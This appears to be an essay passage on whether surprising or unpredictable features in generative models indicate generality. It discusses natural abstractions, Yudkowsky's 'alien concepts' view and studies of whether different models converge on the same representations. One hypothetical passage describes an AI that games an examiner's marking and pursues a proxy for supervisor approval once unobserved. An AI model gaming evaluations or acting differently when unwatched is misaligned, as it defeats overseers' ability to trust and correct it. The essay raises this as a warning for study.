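The right-hand ratio is the odds that the model is general, given the transfer. Surprise raises those odds only if useful variables surprise people more often in general models than in narrow ones. Suppose the odds are even after the transfer. If 30 percent of useful variables are surprising in both kinds of model, the odds stay even. If 40 percent are surprising in general models and 20 percent in narrow ones, the odds become two to one in favour of generality.

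Nobody seems to have measured these rates. The cases give little reason to expect a large difference between them. Depth was a familiar concept and transferred widely, while the ideas that surprised the grandmasters came from a program that only plays chess.

Surprise can provide indirect evidence of real transfer. When a model does well on a new task, its developers may have prepared it for the task without saying so, for example by including depth maps in its training data. They can't have deliberately prepared it for a variable they had never thought of, so surprise makes this explanation less likely. The training data could still have prepared the model by accident, because a collection of web pictures contains many things that nobody chose to put there. Searching the training data would be a better check.

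Even without the claim about surprise, evidence of transfer isn't enough to show generality. One useful variable shows transfer to one task, but generality also requires breadth and efficient learning. To show that a model is becoming general, researchers need to compare it with earlier models. They could do this without measuring surprise, by counting the new tasks that each model's variables help with and the examples it needs for each.

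A defender of the original argument could reply that finding what people missed is a sign of a wide search. A learner limited to ideas people already had would never surprise them, and a general learner probably has to search through many ideas that nobody gave it. I think this is the best argument for treating surprise as some evidence of generality, but it has three problems.

Searching widely within one task is different from being able to do many tasks, as AlphaZero shows.

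The number of surprises also depends on how many features researchers examine. If one feature in 1,000 looks new and useful by luck, a dictionary of 10,000 features will contain about ten of them, and a dictionary of 30,000 will contain about 30, even if both come from the same model. A fair comparison would use the same number of features from each model and include a model with random weights.

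People may also have missed something because they were not looking for it. A generator learns whatever lowers its error, including the white bars at the top and bottom of a picture. Researchers left those bars off their list of object classes because the bars were uninteresting, not because finding them took a wide search.

### Unpredictable to whom, and with what

The argument for opacity starts from the fact that predictability is a relation between a model, an observer and a tool. For a feature $f$, an observer $o$ and a tool $t$, we could write

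$$A(f,o,t) = \text{accuracy of } o \text{ on } f \text{ using } t - \text{accuracy by chance}.$$

Calling a feature "unpredictable" leaves out $o$ and $t$. Researchers have changed $A$ substantially by changing only the tool, for example by showing people natural photographs instead of synthetic images.

A cryptographic hash function shows that a feature can be unpredictable without being general. SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and changing one pixel of a photograph gives each bit about an even chance of changing. If a feature is active whenever the first bit of a photograph's string is 1, people could study a million photographs with the feature and a million without it and still predict the next one correctly only half the time.

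The same people would score 100 percent with a laptop, because the rule for computing the hash is public. In a keyed version, the computer mixes in a secret password before computing the hash. Even with a laptop, people can then do no better than guess the feature unless they have the password, which lets them predict the same function perfectly.

The feature would also be useless for nearly everything a generator does. Two almost identical photographs of a dog get unrelated strings, so the feature can't help a model recognise dogs, draw them or measure how far away they are. It isn't an abstraction, because it doesn't keep what matters about a picture. A trained generator is very unlikely to contain it, since it would not lower the error. We therefore can't use the example to estimate how common such features are in real models, but it shows that a feature can fail a prediction test and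 have no generality at all.

Depth is the opposite case, since people predict it easily and it helps with many tasks. Generality and unpredictability can each occur without the other, so we need evidence from real models to claim that they tend to go together.

The opacity argument also has a weakness. Whether people can predict a feature depends partly on the people, but their failure can still be evidence about the feature. A box being too heavy for a child is partly a fact about the child, but if a crane can't lift it either, we have learned something about the box. Similarly, if many trained people using many different tools failed to predict a stable and useful feature, the feature itself would probably be unusual. Anyone who always replies that a better tool might come along makes the opacity argument impossible to refute.

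Researchers could deal with this by choosing the tools and the amount of practice in advance. They could also plant a few known variables, about as complex as the unknown one, in a test model and have people try to learn them. If people usually learned the planted variables but never the unknown one, the tools would be a less likely explanation for the failure. But the result would still suggest only that the unknown variable is hard for people, not that the model is general.

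### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The hash feature is hard to predict but useless, whereas other variables could be useful and still invisible to people. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with random noise whose standard deviation is 1. In pictures of cats, a fixed pattern makes some pixels 0.02 brighter than average and others 0.02 darker. In pictures of dogs, the pattern is reversed. Someone who knew the pattern and looked at a single pixel would correctly guess cat or dog 50.8 percent of the time.

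A network can add up all 10,000 pixels after flipping the sign of those that should be darker in cats. The noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, while its average is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$$

for cats and −200 for dogs. The sum has the right sign unless the noise moves it by more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the network is right 97.7 percent of the time. To a person, both kinds of picture look like noise.

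This also explains how an invisible change can alter a network's answer. Shifting each pixel by 0.04, or 4 percent of the noise, turns the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Real image classifiers are similarly vulnerable. Pixel changes too small for people to notice can make them give the wrong answer, and pictures changed in this way are called adversarial examples.

The pattern might come from something real about cats, such as a fine texture in their fur. It could also come from the cameras, whose sensors leave a faint fixed pattern in photographs that forensic analysts can use to link a picture to a device. If one camera took most of the cat pictures and another took most of the dog pictures, a network could learn to recognise the cameras, which would not help with pictures from a third camera.

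A person who could not see the pattern would fail the prediction test whether or not the variable is general. To find out if it is, researchers would need pictures from new cameras.

The example also complicates the opacity reading, because a better tool would explain this variable without making it visible. Researchers could write down all 10,000 signs and understand the calculation completely, but nobody would learn to do it by eye. The rule is only a weighted sum, and people can't apply it because their eyesight and memory are limited. Researchers who find an unteachable feature should therefore check whether people fail to understand the rule or understand it but can't apply it.

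### Does the world supply the concepts?

How many strange variables we should expect depends on how much the world itself determines what a learner will find. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that it determines a great deal. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability.* The information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, we only need to know the gear's angle.
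- *Human-compatibility.* These small summaries are the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of learners, including neural networks, arrive at roughly the same summaries.

In an early test of abstractability, Wentworth simulated a random network of variables and compared two distant groups of 110 variables each. Somewhere between three and ten numbers captured the information one group gave about the other. This supports abstractability in a simple linear system, but it is no evidence for human-compatibility, because people don't have concepts for the parts of a random network.

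The hypothesis allows for concepts that people have not met yet. People who have always lived near the equator might have no concept of snow, but they would recognise it as a kind of thing soon after seeing it. If the hypothesis is true, most unforeseen variables in generative models should likewise be easy enough to teach, even if they have no name.

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts mainly because they are alike. It describes a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a player can change the colour of any square. Two players see the board in the same way and differ only in their goals. One gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The other gets points for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have too little memory to treat every square separately,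 the first will probably develop the concepts "top" and "bottom", and the second "rim" and "middle".

The essay makes similar points about senses, surroundings and physical limits. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a spider that attended lectures on Bulgarian history would not form the concept "Bulgaria". The essay says that once the hypothesis requires all of these to be similar, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems will have identical concepts.

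A defender of the hypothesis replied that learners do need mostly the same environment, but not the same goals or limits. Learners can also overcome differences in their senses, as people did when they developed the concepts of infrared and radio. The defender said that if systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, as long as the goals required fairly general abilities, because narrow systems might use only some of the natural abstractions.

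This condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can dismiss any system that fails to converge as too narrow. It also ties the hypothesis to generality, which creates a problem for the argument at the start of this section. If more general systems converge on natural abstractions, and people use those same abstractions, then greater generality should make a model's variables *less* surprising.

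The defender's other prediction, which is easier to test, is that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so we should not find learners using a continuous range of slightly different concepts. The program that draws squares seems to be a counterexample, because nearly any rotation of size and brightness would work equally well.

Wentworth's later mathematical work suggests an answer. According to *An Ontology of Representations*, a critical essay, he defines a "natural latent" by two conditions. Parts of a system must be approximately independent once we know the latent, and we must be able to recover the latent from any one part. The temperature of still air roughly meets both conditions. We can measure it in any corner of a room, and once we know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one corner tells us almost nothing more about those in another.

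But these conditions determine only what information a latent contains, and a network can encode the same information in different ways. For example, a rotated pair of features, each mixing size and brightness, contains the same information as size and brightness separately. Two models could therefore have all the same natural abstractions, even though one has readable features and the other has unreadable mixtures. Unreadable features would then be common even if the hypothesis were true, as the opacity reading predicts.

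### Alien concepts and quantum fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects much less overlap. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called the thinking of AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He added that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably not translate well into human thought even if we could see past the numbers. He therefore made two separate claims, that the numbers are opaque and that the content behind them is alien.

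In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he gives about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right. As Wentworth describes the worry, a translation of a human concept into an AI's internal terms may exist but be extremely long. This matters to both of them because people have to express an AI's goals in human concepts, and the AI may have no close equivalents.

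Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more moderate than his list. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more differences in concepts about possible actions, and the most in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that makes no effort in the human sense might sort problems by which of several methods work on them and have no general notion of ease.

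On Yudkowsky's later view, the abstractions learned by models of images, proteins and DNA should overlap most with people's, because these models mainly describe the outside world. Finding familiar variables such as depth and gloss is therefore only weak evidence against that view. It is stronger evidence against the 2022 statement, which was about a model trained to predict text, but still limited, because researchers found most of these variables by looking for them.

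To illustrate how an AI's concepts might fail to match people's, Wentworth imagines an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields, the basic ingredients of matter in current physics. People exist in the simulation as patterns in the fields, but the AI never uses the concept of a person. It could still pass an exam by simulating what would happen after each possible answer and choosing the one that led the examiner to record a high mark.

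The difficulty comes when there is no examiner. Suppose developers reward the AI for actions that a supervisor approves of. While the supervisor is in the room, the AI can predict approval as a physical event, such as a hand pressing a button. Once the supervisor leaves, the AI has to represent "what the supervisor would approve of" in some other way. It might use a pattern of fields that happened to match the supervisor's judgements during training but that no person would recognise as approval.

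This is a useful warning that correct answers do not reveal which variables produced them, much as nearly perfect taxi routes did not reveal whether the model had a good map. But no real system could work this way. A full quantum description of just 300 particles with two states each requires

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any model that fits in a computer must summarise, and this is the pressure that Wentworth expects to produce natural abstractions. It does not prove him right, because a model could summarise the world compactly in a way that people don't.

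Another objection, from a commenter on Wentworth's post, is that an AI with completely foreign concepts could not understand our books or equations, so it would have to redo centuries of science by itself. This seems right about a complete mismatch, but an AI could share our concepts of electrons and magnets and still lack our concept of approval.

### Measuring agreement between models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea that is easier to measure, the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality.

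Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take $n$ pictures with captions. For each picture $i$, an image network picks out the set $N^a_k(i)$ of the $k$ pictures it represents most similarly, and a language model picks out the set $N^b_k(i)$ whose captions it represents most similarly. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^a_k(i)\cap N^b_k(i)|}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and three of a picture's nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that picture scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with an image network.

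Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with many more pictures to choose from.

| Pictures available as neighbours | Overlap, 10 nearest | Overlap, nearest only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even in the small collection, the models agreed on only about 1.4 of the ten neighbours. In the large one, they agreed on fewer than one neighbour in 100. That is still around 12,000 times more than chance, because random choices from 15 million pictures would almost never match. (The paper says about 800 times, which would be right for one million pictures.) So the two models clearly share something, but not much of the fine detail.

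With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. If there is only one other picture of a car, it will be the car's nearest neighbour in both models. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1 percent of the pictures, so that it grew with the collection, the agreement stayed stable. Agreement between models of the same type also stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't lower every score.

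They also found that the trend with more capable language models levelled off among recent models and was much weaker with a million pictures. Richer captions did not remove the disagreement over fine detail.

Other measures of similarity have a different problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of them rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks describe the same $n$ inputs with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent random numbers, each with variance 1. The covariance between any two of these numbers should be zero, but in a finite sample its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. Adding up all the pairs gives

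$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

which grows as the networks get wider. After the usual normalisation, the false similarity is roughly proportional to the width divided by the number of inputs.

Adding layers causes a similar error. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

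To correct both errors, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that each item in one network is paired with a random item in the other, and then recompute the score many times. They set the new zero at a level that shuffled scores rarely reach. If that level is 0.30 and the real score is 0.44, a linear rescaling gives

$$\frac{0.44-0.30}{1-0.30} = 0.20.$$

When the original study reported the best of many layers, they also take the best of many layers after each shuffle.

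After this correction, the growing similarity in the overall arrangement of the representations largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on these neighbour relationships.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that this is agreement about fine detail, because the ten nearest of about 1,000 items are the nearest 1 percent, a fairly coarse group. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that overlap between neighbours does not constrain distances, whereas the idealised theory behind the platonic hypothesis implies that distances should match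 too. Two models can get a perfect overlap score even if one places an item's two neighbours at distances of 1 and 2 and the other places them at 1 and 50.

This work seems to support a modest convergence between models, on broad categories that people already have names for. The remaining disagreement is not evidence of alien concepts. In the car example, one model gives more weight to the angle and the other to the make, both of which are familiar to people. Two narrow models may also agree because they learned from similar data, so agreement does not show that either one is general.

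*An Ontology of Representations* develops this last point into an objection to all such hypotheses. Many vision networks learn edge detectors, but this agreement is unsurprising because edge detectors are close to the best way to encode small patches of a photograph. Agreement about higher-level concepts may come from the data, since people choose what to photograph, build the instruments and decide which measurements to keep. Defenders can answer that enough different kinds of data would remove these biases. The essay's reply is that even a collection of satellite images, medical scans and protein structures contains only what human instruments measure.

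The possibility that human choices have shaped the training data is a good objection to the claim that networks are discovering reality as it is in itself. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they will have concepts people can learn. Models trained on such data should end up with more familiar concepts, which gives us another reason to doubt that current generators contain many alien variables.

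### Are more capable models easier to read?

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, has suggested that as models improve, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity to represent the world cleanly. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that point, they may find better concepts that people do not have, and become harder to understand again.

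The idea is attractive because it could reconcile Wentworth and Yudkowsky: Wentworth could be right about models near human ability, and Yudkowsky about models far beyond it. The history of science also makes the later decline plausible. A physicist in 1800 would have found quantum mechanics much harder to follow than a slightly better version of Newton's mechanics.

But a curve that goes down, up and down again can fit almost any result. Larger models can be placed on the rising part if they are easier to read, or on one of the two declines if they are harder. To test the idea, researchers would have to say in advance where the turning points are. It is also unclear what to measure along the horizontal axis, since a model can be far better than people at chess or at predicting proteins and unable to do anything else.

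In an early study from 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no clear rise in how well people could predict the units of image-recognition networks as the networks grew or were trained on more pictures. The models in that study are now dated, and its multiple-choice test had a flaw that Colin and colleagues later identified. The less predictable features that Colin and colleagues found in foundation models could be the start of Olah's final decline, or a result of features spreading over more of the picture.

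The evidence from protein models looks different, since a larger version of ESM-2 had features for more known biological concepts than the smallest version did. But the share of readable features can fall while their number rises, so a study that reports only one of these could support either side, depending on which it reports.

A network can make the same mistakes as people without having readable parts, as the PixelVAE did with gloss. Two networks that behave alike may also differ internally. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models agreed in function although their internal representations did not align.

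Selective reporting may make networks look more readable than they are. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn the same features and circuits, but called their evidence anecdotal. *An Ontology of Representations* notes that researchers more readily notice clean features, such as curve detectors, than messy ones, such as a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A messy neuron might reflect superposition, which a better tool could separate, or it might be a combination useful to that one network.

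Good performance doesn't guarantee transferable concepts either. In a comment on the essay, one developer describes training the same kind of network on two collections of text. On a collection small enough to memorise, the network reached 97 percent training accuracy, but what it learned did not transfer at all. On a larger collection, it reached only 43 percent, yet it sorted unfamiliar novels into coherent groups. The report is informal and gives few details, but it fits the idea that a model that has to compress its data may learn more reusable variables than one that can store everything.

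A better test of scale would train one type of generator at five or more sizes on the same pictures. Researchers would draw features at random from each model, including the diffuse ones, and give people the same amount of practice with the best available tools. They would also remove each feature and measure the effect on tasks the generator was not trained for. The generality reading would gain the evidence it now lacks if the features that mattered most for new tasks became harder to predict as the models grew, even after controlling for how much of the picture each feature covered.
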